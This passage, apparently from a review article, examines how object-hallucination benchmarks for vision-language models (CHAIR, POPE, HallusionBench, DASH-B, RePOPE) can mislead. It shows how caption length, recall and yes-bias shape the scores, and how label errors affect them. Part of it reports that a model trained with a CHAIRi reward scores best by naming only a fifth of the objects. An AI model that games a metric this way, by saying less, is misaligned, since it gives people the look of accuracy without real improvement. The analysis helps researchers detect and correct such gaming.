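| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0% | 12.6% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 0.23 |

InstructBLIP had the lowest rate of all 12 models at 20 words, but at 80 words its rate was far above Gemini-Pro-Vision's.

LeHaCE also makes results depend less on the choice of instructions. Wei and colleagues compared results across separate sets of five instructions. For InstructBLIP, the standard deviation between sets was 50% of the mean for average CHAIRs and 11% for the LeHaCE version. With only three instructions per set, the fitted line can be very inaccurate, and LeHaCE more than doubled the variation for LLaMA-Adapter-v2. The method cannot work with a single instruction.

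The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones show the same link in at least one field. *HalluCXR* (2026) finds that the length of an answer about a chest X-ray predicts fairly well whether it contains a hallucination. When an answer with a hallucination was paired with one without, the hallucinated answer was longer 78% of the time across all models, and 90% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Hallucinations appeared in 35% of answers between 173 and 413 characters long and in 97% of those above about 1,900. The shortest answers were an exception, with a higher rate of 59%, mostly because one model gave short and inaccurate answers.

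A longer answer has more places for an error, which is enough to explain a rise in CHAIRs. By the formula above, CHAIRi rises only if the later mentions are wrong more often than the earlier ones. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, cut off LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions after a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words). CHAIRi was 10.7% with a limit of 64 tokens, 13.8% with 80 and 17.9% with 128. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* attributes the increase to the model's growing reliance on the text it has already written, rather than to length itself. In either case, ending the caption early removes its least accurate part.

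### Methods that reduce hallucination and recall together

Many methods for reducing hallucination change how a model selects words without changing its weights. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six such methods on three open 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP). They measured coverage alongside each hallucination score and found that the two tended to rise and fall together. CHAIRs correlated with recall at 0.73, and the share of AMBER answers containing an error correlated with AMBER's Cover at 0.70.

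The methods AFTER and AGLA lowered both hallucination and recall, while VCD and M3ID raised both. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, which boosts words that depend more on the image than on the surrounding text. This produced longer captions with more real objects and more invented ones. CAAC and CEI lowered hallucination and kept recall about the same. No method both lowered hallucination and raised recall.

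I would not put much weight on the exact coefficients.

 

Both correlations appear with the results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. If they describe only that model, each is calculated from about seven points (six methods and ordinary decoding). With so few points, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.96. Fazli is also the lead author of CAAC and CEI, the two methods that did best. The researchers ran every method with its published settings instead of tuning it to each model.

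Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, had already found that existing methods improved precision but lowered recall, and they identified a likely cause for methods that increase the weight a model gives to every part of the image as it writes. In LLaVA-1.5, this kept the pattern of weights nearly fixed for the whole caption, when it would normally shift from region to region, and the captions covered fewer objects. Their own method, SPARC, boosts only the parts of the image whose weight has just risen. They report that it improves both precision and recall, in automatic tests and in human evaluation, so the loss of coverage seems avoidable.

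Comparing CHAIRs with CHAIRi is a quick first check. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes results for a method called VTI, which lowered CHAIRs from 53% to 36% while making captions 18% shorter. CHAIRi did not improve, so object mentions were no more accurate on average. A lower CHAIRi would not rule out shorter captions as the cause, because stopping early can lower CHAIRi as well.

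### Stopping the original model early

Lee measured how much stopping early can lower hallucination scores. The study covers four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had made by preference training, in which developers collect pairs of answers and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. RLAIF-V used feedback from other AI models, CHAIR-DPO ranked answers with a reward based on CHAIR, CSR had the model score its own answers with help from an image-matching tool, and HA-DPO used rejected answers with hallucinations inserted.

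All four hallucinate less than the original on CHAIR, and all four also name fewer objects:

| Model | Recall | Words per caption | Distinct objects per caption | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 | 76.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 | 78.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 | 76.5 |
| CSR | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 | 75.7 |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 | 77.3 |

None of the differences in F1 from the original model is statistically significant.

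To see what the original model could do by saying less, Lee made it stop sooner. At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token, including an end-of-sequence marker that finishes the text. Lee added a constant $b$ to the marker's score. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, the new caption is simply the old one cut off at the first step $t$ where

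$$\log p_t(\text{end}) + b \;\geq\; \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \log p_t(v)$$

A single run of the model therefore supplies the captions for every positive value of $b$. As $b$ grows, recall and CHAIRi both tend to fall, and together they trace out a stopping curve. Let $S(r)$ be the original model's hallucination rate when it stops early enough to have recall $r$. For a trained model with hallucination rate $H$ and recall $R$,

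$$\text{raw gain} = H_{\text{original}} - H, \qquad \text{gain at equal recall} = S(R) - H$$

$$\text{share reproduced by stopping} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain at equal recall}}{\text{raw gain}}$$

Lee chose $b$ using half of the images and made the comparison on the other half, so that $b$ would not be fitted to chance features of the test images.

RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, a drop of 11.0 points. When the original model was stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi was 7.7%. Stopping early therefore reproduced 6.7 of the 11.0 points, or 61%, without any training. The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 MSCOCO images, the three shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO lowered CHAIRi too little for a meaningful percentage, and it had no measurable advantage at equal recall on either set.

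The comparison at equal recall looks like this on the first set:

| Trained model | CHAIRi: trained / original stopped early | CHAIRs: trained / original stopped early | Words: trained / original stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% / 7.7% | 14.8% / 22.4% | 93 / 52 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% / 6.3% | 14.0% / 18.6% | 78 / 48 |
| CSR | 5.5% / 6.8% | 21.0% / 20.0% | 75 / 49 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% / 10.6% | 38.6% / 34.6% | 84 / 67 |

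CSR reduced CHAIRs from 47.2% to 21.0%, but the original model gets 20.0% by stopping early, so the reduction is not evidence of a major improvement. CSR's small remaining lead on CHAIRi may be partly due to repetition. At equal recall, its captions contain 6.2 object mentions against the original model's 4.3, and repeated mentions of real objects lower CHAIRi.

Matching captions by length misses most of this effect because a model can name fewer objects without writing fewer words. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than the original model but names a third fewer distinct objects. When Lee stopped the original model's captions early to match the trained models' word counts, this reproduced only 0 to 24% of the gain. Someone who checked only length would have concluded that most or all of the improvement was real.

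The trained models do not simply stop too soon, however. Lee also lowered the end marker's score to make RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, but the models recovered only 2 to 9% of the recall they had lost on CHAIR, and 94 to 96% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that had already named the people and the cake. The original model's caption of the same image named almost half of the objects that the trained model had missed. The stopping curve is best read as a baseline for what a trivial change can achieve, and Lee does not claim that it explains what the training did.

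### What survives at equal recall

Part of the improvement remains after this correction. At equal recall, RLAIF-V kept an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 CHAIRi points across the two sets of images, CHAIR-DPO kept 2.4 to 4.6, and CSR kept 1.3 to 2.5. CSR's advantage was clearly above zero only on the second set. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V's coverage fell by less than 2 points, stopping reproduced 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, 64% of CHAIR-DPO's and all of CSR's.

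Another of Lee's tests suggests that RLAIF-V's remaining advantage comes from the image. Lee took the original model's captions and measured how each trained model changed the probability of every object word in them. RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of hallucinated objects by 4.2 more than that of real ones. When Lee swapped in a different image, the difference shrank to 0.9. For the other three models, the difference was small and no larger with the right image than with a wrong one. But RLAIF-V became less accurate on yes/no questions, so the advantage may not extend beyond captions.

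Lee then used software to add to each trained model's caption the objects that only the original model had named, provided it had named them with high confidence. On the second set, this brought recall to within a point of the original model's 80.1%. The share of distinct objects that were hallucinated was 21.6% for RLAIF-V, 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8% for CSR, compared with 26.9% for the original model. Much of the apparent improvement disappeared once the captions covered about as much as before. When Lee stopped the original model slightly early to match recall exactly, only RLAIF-V still had a lower share of hallucinated objects.

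Only 41 to 45% of the appended objects were correct and the rest were hallucinated, yet the captions' F1 rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points. This follows from the F1 formula, because at an F1 of around 77, adding objects raises the score as long as more than about 39% of them are correct.

Sandhu and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that some gains are real. They linked hallucination to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input affect each new word. They retrained only those heads and penalized object words whenever the heads gave little weight to the image. On 400 images, CHAIRs fell from 37% to 23%, but average length also fell from 61 words to 30, and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. The training encouraged brevity because the preferred answers were MSCOCO's short human-written captions.

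To test whether shorter captions explained the result, Sandhu and colleagues limited both models to 64 tokens. Their model's CHAIRs score was still 23% lower than the original's, at 21.5% against 28.0%. With a limit of 128 tokens, it was 58% lower. They acknowledge that the same limit does not make the captions equally long. Under the 64-token limit, their model wrote 28 words on average and the original wrote 50. Length alone would also be expected to widen the gap at higher limits, since the original model's captions kept getting longer.

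Their figures allow a comparison at more similar output lengths. With the 128-token limit, the retrained model averaged 44 words, somewhat fewer than the original with the 64-token limit. CHAIRs was 21.5% for the retrained model and 28.0% for the original, and CHAIRi was 9.2% and 10.7%. Some of the reduction probably remains when lengths are similar, but the difference in CHAIRi is small enough to be chance. Only a comparison at equal recall would show whether the retrained model names as many real objects at that length.

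### Training a model on the score

The incentive to say less becomes strongest when developers use the metric as the training target. Nguyen and colleagues did this with InstructBLIP through reinforcement learning, which generates captions, scores them and adjusts the model towards those with higher scores. In one version the reward was 1 − CHAIRi. In another it was an F1 score over the objects in the caption and the image. They tested both on MSCOCO:

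| Reward | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original InstructBLIP) | 27.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% |
| 1 − CHAIRi | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| F1 over objects | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

The model trained on CHAIRi has the best hallucination scores in the table, but it mentions only a fifth of the labelled objects. A paper that reported only CHAIR would rank it first. The F1 version scores half a point worse on CHAIRi but keeps almost all of the original recall. Its captions are shorter (81 tokens against 110), which Nguyen and colleagues attribute mainly to the removal of redundant and hallucinated details.

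This is the clearest case here of a large reduction in hallucination with almost no loss of coverage. But the reward and the test use the same 80 categories, so the result doesn't cover objects outside them, such as windows and curtains. The researchers also trained each model only once. On Visual Genome, a dataset with many more kinds of object, they report a smaller but still substantial drop in the share of captions with a hallucination, from 72% to 43%.

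CHAIR-DPO, whose training also used a reward based on CHAIR, had the lowest recall of the four models in Lee's study. In video captioning, *EVA-Cap* (2026) reports that adding a reward for precision to one for completeness shortened captions from 748 tokens to 625 and reduced hallucination overall. But the captions missed more of what happened, and hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9.

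### Choosing a check

The four main checks differ in what they require and in what they can miss:

| Check | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting recall | Labels for the objects in each image | Does not say how much lost recall a given gain is worth |
| F1 | The same labels | Fixes that exchange rate arbitrarily and can reward unlikely guesses |
| Hallucination at equal length | Captions from at least four or five instructions | Misses models that write long captions about few objects |
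| Hallucination at equal recall | Labels and control over when the original model stops | Shows only what stopping early can reproduce |

Recall is the minimum to report, because any script that computes CHAIR already has the labels needed to calculate it. If recall holds steady while CHAIRi falls, the model has not improved its score by naming fewer of the labelled objects, though it may still have dropped objects outside the list. If both fall, the two scores alone don't show whether the model became more accurate or more cautious, and a comparison at equal recall is more informative than F1. Length curves are more useful for comparing unrelated models, which share no original model whose captions could be stopped early for comparison.

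Lee's stopping curve has been tried on one model from 2023, with one prompt and greedy decoding, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. The original model can also do better than the curve. When Lee replaced "in detail" with "briefly" in the prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while recall fell by only 1.5 points, to 79.0%. HA-DPO, which uses preference training, had a CHAIRi of 12.1% and a recall of 76.2%. The difference between HA-DPO and the shorter prompt may be chance, but a new method should at least beat this prompt change. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can run the comparison.

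## Asking yes/no questions about the image

With yes/no questions, a model can't improve its score by naming fewer objects, because the researcher picks the objects. Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) on this idea in 2023.

"Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models" (2023) criticized CHAIR mainly for its sensitivity to the wording of the request. For LLaVA, an open model from the same year, CHAIR_S (the share of captions that mention an object not in the image) rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption". The paper also objected to CHAIR's hand-written rules for finding object words, which nobody had adapted to the way these models write. Yes/no answers don't vary in length and need hardly any parsing.

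### How POPE works

POPE uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with more than three labelled objects each. Every photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects in the picture and three are about absent ones. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test:

| Version | Absent objects | Possible example for the kitchen photograph |
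|---|---|---|
| Random | Any categories that are not in the image | giraffe |
| Popular | The categories most common in the whole dataset | car |
| Adversarial | The categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the image | knife |

Each version has 3,000 questions. A larger edition, which *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses, adds images from two other datasets and has 27,000 questions.

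The kitchen photograph has five labelled objects, so it would qualify for POPE. But POPE could not include a question about the curtain, which is not an MSCOCO category, or about the colour of the cup. A model could answer all six questions correctly and still describe a blue cup and a curtained window.

Let $a$ be the share of questions about present objects that a model answers with yes, and $f$ the share of questions about absent objects that it answers with yes. Only $f$ counts hallucinations. Since half of the questions are of each kind,

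$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+a-f}{2}, \qquad \text{yes-rate} = \frac{a+f}{2}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+f}, \qquad \text{recall} = a, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2a}{1+a+f}$$

Recall means something different here than it does for captions. A model can have a POPE recall of 100% and still write captions that leave out most of the objects.

InstructBLIP did best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, but its results got steadily worse as the absent objects became more plausible. The last column follows from the other figures:

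| Version | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate | Yes to absent objects ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 89.3 | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 83.5 | 62.6% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 78.5 | 69.0% | 44.6% |

Recall stayed at 93 to 94% throughout, so the entire decline came from false yes answers. The model wrongly answered yes for almost half of the absent objects, yet its F1 was 78.5, which seems respectable.

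### What a model can score without looking

Three ways of answering that ignore the image show what the scores are worth:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| Always no | 50% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The three have the same accuracy but different F1 scores. F1 credits only correct yes answers, so a model that always says no scores zero even though it answers half the test correctly.

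Models that do look at the image face the same incentive. Rearranging the formulas gives

$$\text{F1} = 1 - \frac{2\,(1-\text{accuracy})}{1 + 2 \times \text{yes-rate}}$$

so of two models with equal accuracy, the one that says yes more often has the higher F1. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. One says yes to 90% of present objects and 30% of absent ones, for an F1 of 0.82. The other says yes to 70% and 10%, for an F1 of 0.78. The second model hallucinates a third as often and gets the lower score, yet Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric.

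They also reported the yes-rate, and their own results show why it is needed. On the popular version, MultiModal-GPT said yes to every question and scored exactly 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.67. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl said yes to between 95 and 99% of questions in all three versions, with F1 scores between 66 and 69. Without the yes-rate, those scores might pass for mediocre eyesight. A reader who has both the accuracy and the yes-rate can recover the hallucination rate:

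$$f = \text{yes-rate} - \text{accuracy} + 0.5$$

The same bias weakens the evidence that POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of each test on LLaVA and found a standard deviation of 0.78 points for POPE's F1 scores, compared with 3.22 for CHAIRi. But all four F1 scores were between 66.67 and 68.65, which is about what any model scores if it nearly always says yes, and a model that always said yes would have a standard deviation of zero regardless of the wording.

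### Turning the question around

A better test of wording is the negated version of POPE that Yan and colleagues used to check its reliability. If a model understands both forms and relies on the image, its accuracy should stay about the same and its yes-rate should flip, from 30% to 70% for instance. These four models did something else:

| Model | Accuracy: original → negated | Yes-rate: original → negated |
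|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 0.791 → 0.500 | 0.325 → 0.021 |
| Otter | 0.661 → 0.461 | 0.759 → 0.804 |
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 0.548 → 0.463 | 0.883 → 0.818 |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 0.548 → 0.497 | 0.202 → 0.184 |

Across all 20 model versions, the correlation between accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on the negated ones was 0.36. Repeating the original questions gave a correlation of 0.9996. The corresponding values for AMBER's yes/no questions were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.9986. With only 20 versions, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.7, so a model's original score did little to predict its score on the negated questions.

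Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to response bias, a habit of favoring one answer whatever the question. But a model can also detect that there is no knife and still misinterpret a negated question about it. The yes-rates help to separate the two explanations. If Qwen-VL-7B had overlooked the negation, it would have given the same answers as before, with a yes-rate of 0.325 and an accuracy of 0.209. Instead it answered no to nearly every question, which looks like a bias triggered by the new wording. Otter's yes-rate stayed high and its accuracy fell below chance, as would be expected if it often missed the negation.

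Qwen-VL-7B must still have used the image to reach its original 79.1%, because by the formula above it said yes to about 62% of present objects and only 3% of absent ones. But the result does show that a yes/no score applies only to the way the question was phrased. The correlation might also be higher for newer models that handle negation well.

### From questions to free descriptions

Most people ask for a description or ask an open question, so the value of POPE depends partly on whether its results carry over to free text. Li and colleagues checked this with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which had fairly balanced yes-rates. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered no, and MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned 5 of 1,445. InstructBLIP had answered yes for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 had done so for 961 of 1,034.

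That is good evidence that a "no" predicts silence, though InstructBLIP's captions averaged only about eight words and would have left out most objects anyway. It leaves open whether a false "yes" predicts a false statement. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 100 MSCOCO images and ten objects that models often hallucinate. They asked about each object wherever it was absent, 890 questions in all, then requested a description of each image and checked by hand whether it named the object:

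| Model | Yes to absent objects | Absent objects named in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 717 of 890 (81%) | 82 of 890 (9%) |
| LLaVA | 753 of 890 (85%) | 49 of 890 (6%) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 432 of 890 (49%) | 46 of 890 (5%) |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that yes/no questions exploit the models' tendency to agree and do not reflect their hallucination. The counts for individual objects support this conclusion. When asked about a book, mPLUG-Owl said yes for all 96 images without one, but it mentioned a book in only 4 descriptions. When asked about a chair, it said yes for 84 of the 89 images without one, and it mentioned a chair in 23 descriptions. Books therefore looked like the worse problem in the yes/no test, although the model invented chairs almost six times as often in its descriptions.

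The gap between 81% and 9% is less damning than it looks, however, partly because a description of a few sentences has room for only some of the ten objects, while the questions covered all ten. Even so, the descriptions contained 82 false mentions in 100 images, nearly one per image, from only ten kinds of object. The two tests also measure different failures, since the questions test whether a model accepts a false suggestion and the descriptions test whether it volunteers a false statement. Accepting a false suggestion matters to someone who asks an assistant whether there is a step ahead, even if the model would never have mentioned one unprompted.

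The experiment also covers only three early models, two of which said yes to almost anything. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer open models. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest POPE accuracy, 88.7%, but 68.2% of its descriptions of the benchmark's images named an absent object. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 88.4% on POPE, and 19.3% of its descriptions did. InternVL2.5-8B may have written longer descriptions, which would explain part of the difference, but nobody could have predicted the difference from a 0.3-point gap on POPE.

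### Pairs that defeat guessing

One repair is to give credit only when a model answers related questions correctly together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, collected 165 images and made 181 edited versions by hand, for example by flipping a picture, changing the numbers in a chart or swapping two states on a map. There are 1,129 yes/no questions. The strictest score is question-pair accuracy:

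$$\text{question-pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly on every version of the image}}{\text{all questions}}$$

If editing the image reverses the correct answer, a model that always says yes or answers from memory gets one version wrong and receives no credit. Some questions, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, are asked both without an image and with a map, which is sometimes altered, to test whether the model answers from the map or from memory.

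| Model | Accuracy over all questions | Question-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 67.6% | 31.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.1% | 9.5% |
| Random answers | 46.0% | 15.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B scored slightly higher than random answering on single questions but clearly lower on pairs, because random answers sometimes change when the image does. Guan and colleagues also report each model's share of yes answers minus the share of questions for which yes was correct. This difference is more informative than the yes-rate alone when the correct answers are not evenly split between yes and no. It was 27 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 7 for GPT-4V.

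HallusionBench includes optical illusions, geometry, charts and sequences of video frames, so a model can fail because it cannot compare two angles. Guan and colleagues attributed only 22% of GPT-4V's failures to prior belief overriding the image, and 46% to misreading the image. The rest were mixed or unclear. A low score therefore suggests weak visual reasoning in general, and only partly a tendency to hallucinate.

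### Harder absent objects

Pairing removes the reward for a constant answer, but it doesn't make easy questions harder. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looks for photographs that lead models to report a particular object that isn't there. It searches billions of web images for scenes associated with the object and keeps those in which the model reports the object but an object detector finds none. It then checks whether similar images have the same effect. Some errors are easy to explain, such as reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in a photograph of a mountainside. It is less clear why PaliGemma, a small open model, reported sausages in photographs of baobab trees.

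They built a benchmark, DASH-B, from these images. It has 1,341 images for which both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B wrongly answered that an object was present, and the same number of images that do contain the object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from the first group. The true negative rate, $1-f$, is the share of questions about absent objects that a model correctly answers with no. For three open models, it averaged 96% on POPE and 49% on DASH-B.

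A model that always answers yes would get 50% accuracy on DASH-B. Augustin and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the true negative rate and recall, which is zero for any model that always gives the same answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna had 53.7% accuracy but a harmonic mean of 18.7%, because it answered yes to about nine out of ten questions about absent objects.

The images in DASH-B were chosen because two strong models of the time had failed on them, so the 49% does not estimate how often models are wrong in ordinary use. Models that share training data or components with those two may also be at a disadvantage. DASH-B is more useful for comparing models and showing that nearly perfect results on MSCOCO's 80 categories do not carry over to unusual scenes.

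### Editing objects out and in

A model that wrongly answers yes when asked whether an image contains a knife may have mistaken a spoon for one, or it may have guessed from the table and bowls. Edited images help separate these causes because the object changes while its surroundings stay the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), some of whom also created POPE, took this approach in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They built POPEv2 from 500 MSCOCO training images, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked models before and after the edit whether the object was there.

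| Model | Yes when the object is visible | No when it is covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported the object in half of the images from which it had disappeared. Within the Qwen2-VL family, the larger models did worse on covered objects, possibly because they are better at inferring what the patch hides. A person who sees a black rectangle between a saddle and a rider's boots might also say there is a horse. That answer is strictly wrong because the image doesn't show one, but it is a milder error than reporting a horse in an empty field.

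The second column can also improve just because a model answers "no" more often. Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B to unlearn its hallucinations, and the share of correct answers on covered objects rose from 49.0% to 84.2%. The yes-rate they report implies that recall fell from 95.4% to about 82%. Overall accuracy still rose by about 11 points, so the model did improve, but by much less than the 35-point gain on covered objects suggests.

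Causal-HalBench replaces an object instead of covering it. Xu and colleagues used an image generator to replace an expected object with an unlikely one, producing 1,387 edited images from 757 originals. They then asked three kinds of question: about an object that remained, about the new object, and about absent objects that usually accompany the removed one.

Questions about absent objects directly test whether a model guesses from context. Kimi-VL-A3B wrongly said yes to 24.8% of them with the original images and to 14.6% once the object that usually appears with the absent one was gone, so a good part of its hallucination depended on that companion object. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 9.0% to 7.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly hallucinated on these questions (2.4% and 1.9%), but it failed to acknowledge 27.3% of the new objects. Xu and colleagues call this last figure a hallucination rate, although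 overlooking a visible object is the opposite error. Some of these misses may also have occurred because the image generator drew the object poorly. The researchers removed poor images by hand and used an image-matching model to check that the new objects were recognisable on average, but some individual objects may still not have been.

### How much room POPE has left

POPE remains a standard test. *InternVL3.5* (2025) used it to evaluate new models, and *ESC* (2026) and *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used it to evaluate new methods. But POPE barely separates current models. The seven open models Xu and colleagues compared scored between 85.9% and 88.7%. In the results Augustin and colleagues collected, InternVL2.5 scored 90.6% on POPE with 8 billion parameters and 90.8% with 78 billion, while its four sizes ranged from 71.7% to 77.5% on DASH-B. With POPE's 9,000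 questions, an accuracy near 88% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points from sampling alone.

When a model scores near 90% on POPE, few of its remaining errors are hallucinations. PaliGemma-2-3B had an accuracy of 88.8% and a true negative rate of 97.3%. It answered yes to under 3% of questions about absent objects and no to about 20% of questions about present ones, so nearly nine out of ten of its errors were missed objects. Some of the rest come from mistakes in POPE's answer key. A newer model that gains two points on POPE has probably become better at spotting small objects, or more likely to answer yes.

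POPE can also miss an improvement. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on images that had fooled it, its accuracy rose by 11.6 points on DASH-B and fell by 0.8 on POPE.

Scores on HallusionBench leave more room for improvement. *InternVL3* (2025) reports scores from 41.4 for its smallest model to 59.1 for its largest. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), two Qwen3-VL models, a Gemini Flash model and GPT-5 mini score between 55.9 and 67.4, and each scores 4 to 7 points higher when it reasons at length before answering. These scores can be compared with GPT-4V's 31.4% only if they are also question-pair accuracies, since GPT-4V scored 67.6% over all questions. The DASH-B results only cover models up to early 2025, so current models may have closed part of that gap.

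## Checking the answer key and how answers are read

A model can lose points on POPE without making a mistake, because the answer key may be wrong or the evaluation script may misread the model's answer. Either problem can change which of two models scores higher, and readers can't detect it from the score alone.

### Relabelling POPE

POPE takes its answers from MSCOCO's labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people look at all 500 images again and agree on yes, no or ambiguous for every question:

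| POPE's answer | Version | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three (same questions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No | Average | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object. MSCOCO lists a motorcycle where the picture shows a scooter, broccoli where it shows parsley on a plate, and a laptop where it shows a mouse and keyboard. The wrong "no" labels usually involve something barely visible, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous questions depend on definitions that MSCOCO's workers applied inconsistently, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

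RePOPE reverses the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions, which leaves between 2,684 and 2,774 of the 3,000 questions in each version.

### Why the corrections reorder the models

Neuhaus and Hein scored the same answers from 17 open models against both sets of labels. These six show the pattern, with F1 averaged over the three versions:

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
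|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

The models that say yes most often fell, and the more cautious ones climbed. When the key wrongly lists a laptop, a model that correctly says there is none loses a point, while a model that says yes gets credit for a hallucination. These effects would partly cancel out if errors were equally common among the "yes" and "no" labels, but errors are more than five times as common among the "yes" labels.

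On the random version of POPE, InternVL2.5-26B had 108 more correct yes answers than Ovis2-4B (1,402 against 1,294). On the random version of RePOPE, its lead was only 37 (1,150 against 1,113). About two thirds of its lead on POPE therefore came from questions with wrong or ambiguous labels.

The ranks make the changes look somewhat larger than they are, because the top four models on POPE were within 0.4 points of each other. But Ovis2-4B went from 0.2 points behind InternVL2.5-26B to 2.9 points ahead, a large gap on this benchmark.

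False positives nearly doubled for most models on the random version, from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B and from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. The models' answers were the same, but about 140 questions had moved from the "yes" group to the "no" group, so every yes to one of them now counted as a hallucination. The effect was large because the models had made so few mistakes on the original "no" questions. On the other two versions, the corrections also removed some false positives, such as a yes about the people behind the glass, so the totals stayed about the same on the popular version and fell slightly on the adversarial one.

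The rate of missed objects also changed. PaliGemma2-3B appeared to miss 20% of the objects present when scored with POPE's labels, but only 10% with RePOPE's corrected labels, so label errors accounted for half of its apparent misses.

RePOPE is no longer balanced between yes and no questions. On its random version, a model that always answers no therefore gets 58% accuracy, and the formula that recovers the hallucination rate from accuracy and yes-rate doesn't work. RePOPE doesn't make the questions harder either, and many models still answer over 90% of both the yes and the no questions correctly.

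### Do other audits agree?

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, checked the 340 of POPE's 9,000 questions on which at least 27 of 30 models contradicted the label. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the images without seeing the labels or the models' answers, and it disagreed with 296 of the labels. In a small sample, a human checker agreed with Claude on all eight disputed POPE labels, though some disputed cases were ambiguous, such as a dining table hidden under plates.

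One estimate is that 8.5% of POPE's labels are wrong. More than half of that figure is an allowance for errors among the questions that were not singled out, and that allowance is based on only five errors in 92 randomly chosen questions. The true share could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. RePOPE's figures, pooled over all 9,000 questions, are 5.5% wrong and another 9% ambiguous.

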